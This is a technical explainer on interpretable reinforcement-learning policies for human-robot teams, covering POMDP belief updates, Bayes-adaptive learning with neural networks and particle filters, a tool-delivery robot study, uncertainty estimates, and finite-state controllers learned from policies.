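# Interpretable Reinforcement-Learning Policies for Human-Robot Teams: High-Level Representations and Uncertainty Estimates

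## Why a human teammate needs to understand a robot's learned policy

Human-robot teaming is the branch of robotics that deals with people and robots sharing a task in a workshop, warehouse or home. In much of this work, the robot learns its behavior through reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a machine tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to increase the total reward. Training produces a policy, the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. The policy is often a neural network, a long list of numerical weights that the person working beside the robot cannot read. Interpretable reinforcement learning tries to produce policies, or explanations of policies, that people can understand.

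A person working with a robot must be able to predict what it will do next and what would make it do something else. For example, *On-Robot Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Nguyen, Katt and colleagues, 2023) describes a task, built with real robots, in which a wheeled robot carries a clamp, a packet of sandpaper and a tape measure from a storeroom to a worker at a bench. The worker needs the tools in a fixed order, but the robot starts without knowing that order and can check the worker's progress only when it is in the workroom. The worker needs to know whether the robot will return with one tool or three, whether to wait for the sandpaper or walk over and get it, and whether a robot that arrives with nothing has broken down.

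### Acting on a belief

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of acting step by step when the true state of the world is hidden. In the notation of Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, leaving aside the time limit that some tasks have, it is a tuple ⟨S, A, Ω, T, O, R, γ, b₀⟩:

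- S is the set of states. At the bench, a state records where the robot is, what it carries and which tool the worker needs next.
- A is the set of actions, such as fetching a given tool or delivering.
- Ω is the set of observations, such as the step the worker has reached.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′.
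- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.
- b₀ is the probability of each state at the start.

Because the robot never sees the state directly, its best action may depend on everything it has done and observed, and that history gets longer at every step. A belief replaces the history. It is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything the robot has observed and done, and it keeps all the information in the history that matters for choosing well. After each action a and observation o the robot computes a new belief b′ from the old belief b:

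b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum updates the old belief to account for the action's possible effects. The factor O then weights each possible state by how likely it makes the new observation, and the sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

Lauri and colleagues illustrate the idea with a two-state textbook problem. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. It starts with a probability of 0.5 for each side. Suppose it listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so both probabilities are still 0.5 before the agent accounts for the noise. Accounting for it gives weights of 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for left and 0.15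 × 0.5 = 0.075 for right, which rescale to probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. Opening the right-hand door now would give an average reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than the −1 for listening again. If the second noise also comes from the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97. The average reward for opening the right-hand door is then about +6.7, and the agent opens it.

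### The same scene, a different action

Someone watching the agent would have seen the same two closed doors before each of its three actions. It listened twice and then opened one of them.

A policy over beliefs is harder to read than a policy over visible states, mainly because the same scene can lead to different actions. A patient observer can learn a fixed policy over visible states by noting which action the robot takes in each scene, but this method fails when the action also depends on the robot's beliefs. The tool robot of Nguyen and colleagues began each episode with the same layout. In the first episode it collected all three tools before delivering any, in the second it took two, and in the third it fetched them one at a time, because its estimate of the worker's habits had changed.

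Such a policy is also hard to write out in full. With two hidden states a belief is a single number, but that number can take any value from 0 to 1, and three tools already allow six possible orders. Exact solvers instead store contingency plans, such as listening and then doing one thing if the noise comes from the left and another if it comes from the right. By Lauri and colleagues' worst-case formula, the tiger problem has 3 plans with one step remaining, 27 with two, 2,187 with three and more than 14 million with four. A solver can discard any plan that isn't the best at any belief, which helps a great deal in small problems, but exact methods still become infeasible when there are many actions and observations. A neural network with a memory doesn't need a list of plans, but its memory is a row of unlabeled numbers, so there may be no explicit belief to look up.

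A robot is even harder to understand when it takes information-gathering actions, which are meant mainly to reduce its uncertainty. Lauri and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that slows at an intersection without signals to find out what pedestrians and other drivers intend, and of a robot arm that uses its first few pushes on an odd-shaped object to find the center of mass. The hidden quantity can also be inside a person. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) treats a person's preferences as unknown parameters and has the robot choose actions partly to learn about them from the person's reaction. These actions can look like indecision to someone who doesn't know what the robot believes. For example, a tool robot that enters the workroom empty and leaves again may have learned which step the worker is on, but the trip looks wasted to the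 worker.

A robot's trip to gather information can also be wasted. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) points out that a planner that maximizes expected information gain can over-explore, returning to situations it is uncertain about even when they are unlikely to reveal the person's goal. Teammates therefore need some way to check whether the robot has a good reason for its actions, rather than an assurance that it always does.

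### What the worker would use an account for

Researchers who study human teams call what is missing at the bench a shared mental model, meaning the expectations teammates share about how they will coordinate, what each one's way of working will lead to, and who does what. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to people and robots, especially in ad hoc teams whose members have had no chance to get used to each other. *Coordinating and Incorporating Trust in Teams of Humans and Robots* (Amato and Marsella, 2022) includes such models in its plan for robots that learn to assist people. Teammates can develop a shared model through practice. Shah's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, had people and a robot repeatedly swap roles until they had learned a joint plan. But practice takes time,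 and a robot that keeps learning can stop behaving the way its partner has learned to expect.

A mental model is general and changes slowly, whereas situation awareness is a person's grasp of the present moment. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) follows the researcher Mica Endsley in dividing situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. At the bench, perceiving means knowing that the robot is in the storeroom with the clamp. Comprehending means knowing that it has gone back for the sandpaper as well because it is unsure which of the two will be needed next. Projecting is the useful part, because the person can expect both tools to arrive together, a little late, and use the time to measure something.

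A camera on the robot would support only perception, the first level of situational awareness. Paleja and colleagues found a similar result in a house-building task in Minecraft, where seeing the robot's screen was enough for perception and explanations helped only at the higher levels. They interrupted the task and asked people what the robot would do next, what it would do if its inputs were different, and what inputs would produce an action the person wanted. Being able to answer these questions is a good working definition of understanding a policy.

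Prediction feeds directly into dividing the work. The National Academies committee expects responsibility for tasks to move between people and machines while the work is going on, so that who is doing what becomes something to track from minute to minute. The worker who can tell that the robot is about to bring the sandpaper leaves it alone and does something else. The robot has the mirror image of this problem, and Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, have a robot estimate which household objects a person does not know have moved, so that it can mention only the ones relevant to the person's next activity. (Their "belief state" is a set of objects with one estimated location each, and not a probability distribution as in a POMDP.)

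A human teammate also needs to know when to rely on the robot. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, describes two ways that reliance can go wrong. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefit. Appropriate reliance means relying on the robot where it is competent and overriding it where it is not. Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior, and add that a person can trust one function of a machine but not another. A worker might sensibly trust the robot's driving but doubt its guess about the next tool, which requires knowing that the robot is guessing.

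Asking people how much they trust a robot does not show whether an explanation of its policy has improved their reliance on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of AI advice. Researchers have to compare what people did with whether the advice was right, case by case, and even then a single score can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice rather than robots, people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice on 66.9% of trials with the fullest display, up from 61.8% with the plainest. The score rose because people became more compliant. They accepted correct advice more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but caught incorrect advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). These rates imply that the advice was right about three times in four, so a participant who accepted all of it would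 have scored about 75%, above the average in every condition. An explanation of a robot's policy could easily make people more compliant in the same way, and the errors they stop catching may be the ones that matter on a factory floor.

When a worker notices an error, they also have to correct it, and the right correction depends on the cause. Suppose the robot brings the tape measure too early. It may be wrong about the order in which the worker needs the tools, in which case the worker should tell it the right order. It may be carrying a spare to save a journey, in which case nothing is wrong. Or the policy may be faulty. In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues saw a fully trained comparison system occasionally go to fetch an unneeded tool while the worker waited for the one it was already carrying. All of these look alike to the worker. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State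 and Action* describes robots that treat a push or a command from a person as evidence about what the person wants, so a correction made for a mistaken reason could teach the robot something false.

### Readable policies and post-hoc explanations

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes interpretability, a property of the model itself, from explainability, which comes from applying a further procedure to a trained model. A human teammate can therefore understand a robot's policy either because the policy itself is readable or because a separate method produces a post-hoc explanation of a policy that is not.

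The same decision tree can be a readable policy or a post-hoc explanation, depending on what it is used for. A small tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions ending in an action, is a readable policy if the robot runs on it. If the robot runs on a neural network and someone fitted the tree afterwards to approximate that network, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and it may be wrong about the very cases where the worker most needs it. Readability also depends on size. One test that Glanois and colleagues use is whether a person could work through the model by hand, and they note that a very deep tree fails it while a tiny neural network might pass.

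Even a perfectly readable policy is not enough to predict what a robot will do if the robot acts on beliefs. Suppose the policy is a decision tree with a single test. If the probability that the worker needs sandpaper next is above 0.9, the robot fetches it, and otherwise it goes to look at the bench. The rule is easy to follow, but to predict the robot's action the worker also needs to know the current probability, which the tree does not contain.

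### Teammates, engineers and certifiers

A good explanation of a policy also depends on who is reading it, and when. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) follows a learning system from development to deployment. Engineers building the system want explanations detailed enough to inspect closely, and the experts who decide whether it is ready need summaries of its behavior and tests of its limits. The person working with it needs something fast and concise that does not get in the way. A certifier has to consider a belief that comes up once in ten thousand hours if the policy's action there is dangerous, but nearly all of the policy is irrelevant at any given moment to a worker whose hands are full.

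The National Academies committee similarly distinguishes display transparency, a real-time view of what the system is doing, from explanation, which gives the reasons afterwards. It judges that people in fast, time-limited work will decide mainly from the display, while explanations improve the mental model they bring to the next occasion. The committee also reports that some researchers think real-time displays matter more for systems that learn, because people's mental models of those systems will often be out of date. Others reply that people under pressure have no attention to spare, so they have to gain that understanding from training beforehand or review afterwards. Both sides may be right about different parts of a robot that acts on beliefs. If the robot has finished training, its teammates can study its rule in advance, but not its belief, which depends on what the robot has seen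 that day.

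## How a robot learns about its human partners by Bayesian inference

The belief update described above works only if the robot already knows T and O, the probabilities of what its actions lead to and of what it will then observe. In the tiger problem, the agent knows from the start that it hears correctly 85% of the time. A robot that meets a new worker has no such probabilities for that worker. Even if it can model its own movement very well, it may not know whether the worker will need the sandpaper before the tape measure. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the robot therefore keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the world, including models of the person, and uses it to choose actions.

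### Putting the unknown model into the state

*Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) extended this kind of learning to problems with hidden states. A Bayes-adaptive POMDP enlarges the state from s to a pair (s, θ), where θ is the model's unknown parameters, and the robot keeps one belief over both. At the bench, s includes the tool the worker needs now, and θ describes the order in which this worker uses tools. The robot can see neither directly, but it can learn about both from a single observation, such as the worker ignoring the clamp.

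The enlarged problem is itself a POMDP with known rules, because Bayes' rule determines how the belief about θ should change with the evidence. A planner can therefore do the learning. When the robot compares actions, it considers what it would know after each one, so a trip to look at the bench scores well when the knowledge would improve later deliveries. The designer does not have to add a separate reward for curiosity. The resulting behavior is optimal only with respect to the prior, the distribution over models that the designer supplies at the start.

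In the simplest version θ is a table of counts. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, write χ(s, a, s′, o) for the number of times that action a in state s has led to state s′ and observation o. The estimated probability of that outcome is its share of the total:

D(s′, o | s, a) = χ(s, a, s′, o) / (sum of the counts for all outcomes of a in s)

Suppose the worker has just finished with the clamp and will want either the sandpaper or the tape measure. A designer with no opinion might start both counts at 1, which gives each tool a probability of 0.5. After the worker has chosen sandpaper three times the counts are 4 and 1, and the probability of sandpaper is 0.8. Had the designer started both counts at 100, the first guess would also have been 0.5, but three observations would have moved it only to 103/203, or about 0.51. The counts therefore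 record how confident the robot is as well as what it expects. (Mathematically, they are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities.)

The robot often can't tell which count to raise because it didn't see the state. Its belief therefore contains many versions of the table, each paired with a different guess about what has happened so far. Katt and colleagues point out that the counts along the true history will approach the true probabilities, but that the robot's belief about those counts may not.

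Tables also grow very quickly, since they need an entry for every combination of state, action, next state and observation. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) reduces the number of entries by modeling separate features of the state. But when Katt, Nguyen and colleagues tested this version on a simulated nine-lane road in *BADDr* (2022), it still needed 10¹³ entries and ran out of memory.

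### From tables to neural networks

BADDr, short for Bayes-adaptive deep dropout reinforcement learning, replaces the table with two neural networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the observation. On the nine-lane road, BADDr with a network of 512 nodes performed nearly as well as a planner that had the true model.

A single network gives a single set of predictions, so BADDr needs some way to represent doubt about the model, and it has two. The designer trains an ensemble, a group of networks in which each member learns from a different simulated version of the world. In addition, every network uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of its nodes each time it makes a prediction. Different selections give different answers, and BADDr treats the spread of the answers as an approximation to the uncertainty that exact Bayesian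 inference would give. Averaging over N random selections w̃ₙ gives the prediction:

p(s′, o | s, a) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ p(s′, o | s, a; w̃ₙ)

After each new experience, the robot makes one small adjustment to the networks' weights so that they assign a higher probability to what just happened. Without these adjustments, the robot could still shift its belief toward the networks that predict best, but that works only if the collection includes a good model from the start. In the tiger problem, Katt and colleagues found that 128 fixed networks did about as well as 8 that kept learning.

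### One decision, step by step

The underlying planner is POMCP, which Silver and Veness (2010) introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. It needs only a simulator of the problem, not explicit tables of probabilities. They used it on a version of the game Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states. The Bayes-adaptive version gives each simulation its own guess about both the model and the state.

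The robot stores its belief as a collection of particles. Each particle is one complete guess about the world: the robot's position, the tools in its basket, the tool the worker needs next, and the weights of a network that predicts how the worker behaves.

1. The planner draws a particle at random and treats it as the truth for one simulation.
2. It simulates a future. At each step it chooses an action, and the particle's model generates the next state and observation. The simulated sequences form a search tree that branches on actions and observations. Inside the tree, the planner picks the action with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c√(log(N(h) + 1) / N(h, a)). Here h is the sequence so far, Q is the average return after that action, N counts visits and c is a constant. The square root favors actions the planner has rarely tried. Once the simulation leaves the tree, the planner typically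 picks actions at random.
3. It adds up the rewards, updates the averages along the path and starts again with another particle. When its budget of simulations runs out, it selects the first action with the highest average return.
4. The robot carries out that action and receives a real observation.
5. To update the belief, the robot repeatedly draws an old particle and simulates the action it has just taken. If the simulated observation matches the real one, it keeps the resulting particle, with its adjusted weights. If not, it throws the result away. It continues until it has a full collection again.

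Suppose the robot offers the clamp and the worker leaves it in the basket. The robot discards simulations in which the worker takes the clamp, so the remaining particles come mainly from models in which another tool is first. This filtering replaces the sums in the exact belief update.

### Why a teammate cannot read the result

The search tree shows why the robot chose an action, because it records the average return for each alternative. Nguyen and colleagues, who used this method on real robots, discard the tree after every decision and build a new one. They store no rule linking beliefs to actions that an engineer could study. To find out what the robot would have done if the worker had taken the sandpaper, the engineer would have to set up that belief and run the search again. Because the search relies on random samples, a repeat search could select a different action when two are almost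 equally good.

The robot keeps what it has learned about the worker longer than it keeps the tree, but that knowledge is no easier to read. Nguyen and colleagues' networks each have three layers of 128 neurons, and therefore well over 16,000 weights. No single weight represents a fact such as "sandpaper comes second," which would have an entry in a table of counts.

### Learning on real robots

Nguyen and colleagues adapted BADDr in 2023 by separating what the robot knew about itself from what it had to learn about people. They split the state into a robot part and a human part, and the transition model into T_r, which describes the robot's movements, and T_h, which describes the person. They showed that the posterior, the distribution over models after taking the evidence into account, splits in the same way:

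p(T_r, T_h | data) = p(T_r | data) × p(T_h | data)

A standard simulator of the robot already supplied T_r, so the robot had to update only the networks for T_h from experience. T_h included the contents of the basket, because whether a tool leaves the basket depends on whether the worker wants it. In simulation, this version did better than the original BADDr when both had the same initial training.

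In the tool-delivery task from the previous section, a wheeled Turtlebot carried the tools and a second robot, a Fetch, handed them over from a table. Each correct delivery earned 100 points, each time step subtracted 1, and fetching a tool carried a separate penalty. The prior assigned equal probability to all possible orders, and the researchers trained one set of networks for each order.

Three tools can come in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. Uncertainty over n equally likely possibilities is log₂ n bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The robot therefore starts with log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of uncertainty. Learning which tool comes first leaves two orders, or 1 bit, while ruling out one tool as the first leaves four orders, or 2 bits.

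How much the robot learns from a delivery depends on how many tools it brings. If it brings only the clamp, the worker takes it with probability 1/3, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty about the order, and doesn't with probability 2/3, leaving 2 bits. On average, 1.67 bits remain. If the robot brings two tools, it finds out which tool is first, because the worker either takes one of them or must be waiting for the third. Bringing all three also reveals the first tool, and the robot can then watch the rest of the order without another trip to the storeroom.

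Collecting all three tools in the first episode was therefore a reasonable plan given the robot's ignorance, but the worker received nothing until the robot had all three. The robot eventually brought one tool at a time, which is optimal because the worker uses the first tool while the robot fetches the next. By the third episode, the return was close to that of POMCP with the true model. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the results over five runs of ten episodes.

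In the second episode, the robot still collected two tools before its first delivery. This is harder to explain, because it had already watched the worker take all three tools in order, and an exact calculation over the six orders would have left no uncertainty. The small adjustments to the weights may have moved the networks only part of the way toward certainty, or the search may have missed the better plan. The 2.58 bits and their decline describe an ideal reasoner, and the robot's actual belief may have been different.

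A second task had two workers in separate rooms, each needing the same three tools in a known order. One worked faster, but the robot didn't know which. With three possible speeds and no ties, there were again six combinations, or 2.58 bits of uncertainty. The robot lost 30 points for each step the faster worker waited and 10 for each step the slower one waited. It needed about ten episodes to perform as well as the planner that had the true model, probably because a working speed is harder to observe than a choice of tool. It learned to collect two copies of the same tool and deliver to the faster worker first.

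The comparisons with other learning methods took place in simulation. DreamerV2, which learns a model of the world and practices inside it, needed about 1,000 episodes of the first task to match what the Bayesian robot achieved in 5. In the two-worker task, the figures were 2,500 and 10. DRQN, a network with a memory that learns the value of each action, was the strongest non-Bayesian method on that task, but it still sometimes served the slower worker first. Much of the Bayesian robot's advantage comes from its prior. It began with six candidate workers, one of them correct, while the other methods had no such list. That advantage is fair if a designer can list the candidates, which was possible here because the simulated and real workers kept to a fixed order and pace.

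The planner ran 1,024 simulations for each decision, which took about 2.5 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues suggest training another network to imitate the planner's choices so that the robot can respond faster. That network would make the policy even harder to read, because there would no longer be a tree.

### Which uncertainties one can read off

A belief over particles contains several kinds of uncertainty that a teammate might want to know about. The simplest is uncertainty about the hidden state. If the worker needs sandpaper now in 870 of 1,024 particles, the robot's probability that the worker needs sandpaper now is about 85%.

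Model uncertainty is doubt about how this worker behaves in general, and it appears as disagreement between the particles' networks. In the tool task, each set of networks started out with one order, so a programmer who labeled the sets could count how many surviving particles descend from each. The labels would become less reliable as learning changed the weights. A safer method is to give all the networks the same input and compare their outputs.

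Outcome uncertainty is the randomness that remains even when the model is known, and it appears inside each network's own prediction. The two add up. Writing H for uncertainty in bits:

H(average prediction) = average H(each model's prediction) + disagreement between models

Suppose the robot gives each of the three tools a one-third chance of coming next, which is an entropy of 1.58 bits. If each network assigns all its probability to one tool, but the networks are split evenly among the three, then all 1.58 bits are model uncertainty, and watching the worker once could remove it. If every network instead predicts that the worker picks at random, all 1.58 bits are outcome uncertainty, and more observation wouldn't help. A display that reads "sandpaper: 33%" looks the same in both cases, although observing the worker is useful only in the first.

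In the tiger problem, one kind of uncertainty shrinks while the other stays. Katt and colleagues started BADDr with a wrong estimate of how often the agent hears correctly. In the run they plot, the estimate settled at the true value of 0.85 over 20 episodes. By then the agent was fairly sure of its model, but it still misheard 15% of the time.

### When the estimates mislead

All of these figures depend on the models the robot is considering. Its probabilities for the six tool orders always add up to 1, even if the worker follows none of them. If the worker uses the tape measure twice, or changes the order from job to job, the robot will reject one order after another until only the least bad one is left. The particles then all represent the same order, which looks like well-founded confidence from outside. If no particle can produce what the robot has just seen, the filtering step can't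 find a match, which at least gives the engineers a sign that something is wrong.

Because the networks keep learning, the robot can move beyond its starting list to some extent. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in simulation by training the prior as if the robot had a 50% chance of correctly perceiving the tools it was carrying, when the true figure was 85%. The robot still learned from far fewer episodes than DreamerV2 and DRQN. But only a probability in the model was wrong, which is a milder problem than a worker whose habits take a form the designer never considered.

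Too few particles can also create false certainty. Katt and colleagues used 1,024 for the tiger problem but only 8 for their largest navigation task. Eight random draws from six equally likely orders would miss any particular order about 23% of the time, and the robot would then treat that order as impossible. Filtering can't restore it, since new particles come only from old ones. Even with 1,024 particles, a habit with a prior probability of one in a thousand has about a 36% chance of being absent.

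Dropout is a further source of error. The designer chooses its rate (Katt and colleagues used 0.5 in some tasks and 0.1 in others) and the size of each learning step, so the spread of the predictions partly reflects those choices. Katt and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't meet the condition under which the updates would be exactly Bayesian. It also performed worse than a table-based method in a task where an aircraft has to avoid an obstacle. The table could express near-certainty about the sensors and doubt about the obstacle by using large counts for the sensors and small counts for the obstacle. The networks had no equally direct way to do this. A robot with a reliable camera and an unfamiliar partner likewise needs to express near-certainty about the camera and doubt about the partner.

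### Recent work with human partners

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 keep the Bayesian belief about the person but express it over a few named possibilities, such as a list of goals, which makes it much easier to show to a teammate than a set of network weights. Much of this work also concerns how far a robot should go to find out what its partner wants.

*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) describes two ways to make a robot probe its human partner. The designer can add a reward for information and tune its weight, or the planner can account for how the robot's beliefs will change and probe only as far as this improves expected performance. The Bayes-adaptive POMDP takes the second approach, which is more principled but needs heavy approximation in all but the simplest cases.

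*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* takes the explicit route, in a kitchen where a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 recipes. The robot looks for critical decision points, which are situations where people with different goals would act differently. It scores a situation by summing the disagreement D between the actions expected under each pair of goals, given the history H:

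M(s, H) = Σ D(actions under goal i, actions under goal j)

If the ingredients for both a salad and a stew are on the counter, whether the person puts the kale in the bowl or the pan shows which dish they are making. The robot therefore does the jobs that many recipes share and leaves the revealing step to the person. In simulation, tasks that needed 18.7 steps on average took 0.70 extra steps with this method, 7.02 with a planner that maximized information gain and 11.0 with a Bayesian method that didn't steer the person toward revealing steps. The tests on a real robot were two case studies with one of the researchers as the partner, so they show that the method runs on hardware but give little evidence of how other people would react to being steered.

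That method assumes the person never switches goals. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *I've Changed My Mind*. Their robot keeps several subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe. When no subset fits a known recipe, the robot treats the goal as changed and searches the history for actions that are still useful. In a demonstration, the researcher began a berry smoothie and then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot soon switched to helping with a fruit parfait. Across 870 pairs of recipes in simulation, it identified the new goal sooner than a Bayesian filter that allowed for changes but relied on recent actions. Planning took 2 to 5 seconds per action, about as long as in the 2023 experiments. The robot still needs a complete list of goals. It gets its goal probabilities from a trained classifier, which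 picked the right recipe for 86.8% of test sequences.

A robot may also have to infer how reliable a person is. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) give an agent an adviser it can ask for help. The adviser's quality, which can be anywhere from random to nearly perfect, is part of the hidden state. In a simulated game of tag with a random adviser, an agent that wrongly assumed the adviser was good asked for help about 22 times per round and scored −15.01. An agent that learned the adviser's quality asked 0.33 times per round and scored better, at −11.28, though slightly worse than an agent that never asked (−10.77).

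The agent that learned so efficiently assumed that an adviser's quality never changes, so it was slow to detect a change when one happened. A version that allowed a 5% chance of change at every step recovered faster, but it kept consulting bad advisers. It asked the random adviser 5.75 times per round, and its score fell to −12.64. A robot that learns about a worker involves the same tradeoff. People get tired and pick up new habits, but a robot that allows for this will also keep checking on workers who haven't changed.

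In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), an automated car estimates two things about another driver over repeated lane-change encounters: the driver's current strategy, which can change quickly, and the driver's opinion of the car, which changes gradually and is represented by a number from 0 (assertive) to 1 (defensive). The car uses both estimates to plan because its own behavior affects that opinion. Explanations would presumably affect it too, so a model of a worker that a robot learned before giving explanations may become inaccurate once the robot starts giving them.

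## Finite-state controllers: policies with memory drawn as small diagrams

Unlike the planner in the previous section, which leaves no lasting rule to study, a finite-state controller is a policy that an engineer can write down once and keep. It is a small machine whose nodes are the robot's memory and whose arrows say how observations change the node. In the notation of Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it is a tuple ⟨N, n₀, δ, η⟩:

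- N is a finite set of nodes.
- n₀ is the node where the robot starts.
- δ(n, o) is the action function. It gives the action, or the probability of each action, when the robot is at node n and observes o.
- η(n, o) is the node-update function. It gives the next node, or the probability of each next node.

The robot only has to remember which node it is at. At each step, it looks up the action and the next node, and can then forget the observation.

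### How a node stands in for a history

The tiger problem from the first section needs only three nodes. The agent mishears equally often on either side, so a noise heard on the left exactly cancels one heard on the right, and the agent only needs to track how many more noises it has heard on one side than on the other.

- At "level," the agent listens. A noise from the left takes it to "left ahead," and a noise from the right takes it to "right ahead."
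- At "left ahead," another noise from the left makes it open the right-hand door and return to "level." A noise from the right makes it listen again and return to "level."
- "Right ahead" is the mirror image.

The node "level" stands for the empty history, for left-right, for right-left-left-right and for infinitely many others. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) writes H(n) for the set of histories that reach node n. In the tiger controller, all the histories in one set produce the same belief, so an engineer could label "level" with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left and "left ahead" with 0.85. (Some researchers let the action depend on the node alone. The tiger controller would then need five nodes, because opening each door would need its own.)

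Other controllers don't have such labels. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, point out that when an algorithm searches for a good controller, its nodes encode whatever the search found useful, which may have no relation to the belief. Their method, RECAP, instead picks a limited number of representative beliefs from simulations and makes each one a node. When an observation arrives, the robot corrects the stored belief by Bayes' rule, acts, predicts the effect of the action and moves to a node that represents the resulting belief. On 11 test problems, RECAP did better than other fixed-memory representations of the same size. Each node also has a probability distribution that a display could show.

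Too few nodes can cost reward however well the designer uses them. Kutay and colleagues prove this with an object that moves around a ring of K positions. At each step a sensor reports either the position, with probability q, or only how far the object has just moved. The robot earns 1 point whenever it names the position correctly. If the sensor never fails and the number of nodes M is a power of two that divides K, the smallest possible loss is

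γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) × (1 − M/K)

With 8 positions, q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the robot loses at least 2.25 of a possible 10 points if it has 4 nodes, and none if it has 8. In *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026) found the same tradeoff in teams of cooperating agents, which performed better as each agent received more memory states.

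### Learning a controller from an existing policy

Some solvers store their contingency plans as α-vectors, which list a plan's value in each hidden state. *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) describes the standard conversion to a controller, which turns each α-vector into a node. Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues developed a more general method in *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (2024). Their method can build a controller from any policy that can be queried for its action after a given sequence of observations.

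Their running example is a grid of four cells. A robot lands in one of them at random and has to reach the bottom-right cell. Its sensor reads b in both left-hand cells, y at the top right and g at the goal. The robot can move up, down, left or right, but half of its moves fail and leave it where it was. The method takes as input a strategy table, which pairs sequences of observations with actions. Here i is the reading before the robot lands, when its only possible action is to start:

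| Observations so far | Action |
|---|---|
| i | start |
| i, y | down |
| i, b | right |

The method adapts L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987 for reconstructing an unknown automaton by means of queries.

**Output queries.** The algorithm builds a second table, the learning table, with a row for each sequence so far and a column for each possible next observation. It fills each entry by looking up the combined sequence in the strategy table. If the sequence isn't there, the algorithm enters † ("don't care").

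| Sequence so far | then i | then b | then y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | start | † | † |
| i | † | right | down |
| b | † | † | † |
| y | † | † | † |

**Closing the table.** At first only the top row is a node, and the other rows show where its arrows lead. Every arrow must end at a node, so each of these rows must match an existing node or become a new one. The rows for i and b match no existing node, so they become nodes, and the row for y matches the one for b. Longer sequences add only rows full of †, so the table is now closed, with three nodes.

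**Equivalence query.** The algorithm compares the controller with every line of the strategy table. In this example they agree. If the policy had instead been to go right after one or two readings of b and up after the third, the rows for "i" and "i, b" would have been identical, so the controller would have used one node for both and kept going right forever. The comparison would then have produced the counterexample "i, b, b, b." The algorithm adds pieces of the counterexample as new columns, where the two rows differ, and so splits them into separate nodes.

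Finally, the algorithm uses the "don't care" entries to shrink the controller by merging nodes. The three nodes in the example never prescribe different actions for the same observation, so they merge into one: start on i, go right on b, go down on y. The robot needs no memory, since going right is correct in both cells it can't tell apart.

The merged controller also covers cases that the strategy table left out. For example, a robot that tries to go right and fails will read b twice in a row, which is not in the table. The single node makes it go right again. That happens to be correct here, but the engineer generally has to check any behavior that merging adds.

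### Computing what a controller achieves

A controller and a POMDP together form a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities and involves no further choices. Each state of the chain is a pair ⟨s, n⟩ of a world state and a node. If o is the observation in state s, the probability of moving from one pair to another is

P(⟨s′, n′⟩ | ⟨s, n⟩) = η(n′ | n, o) Σₐ δ(a | n, o) T(s, a, s′)

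The value V of a pair, meaning the total reward to expect from there on, satisfies

V(s, n) = R(s, n) + Σ P(⟨s′, n′⟩ | ⟨s, n⟩) V(s′, n′)

where R(s, n) is the average reward for the next action and the sum runs over all pairs. There is one linear equation per pair, so a computer can solve them all exactly.

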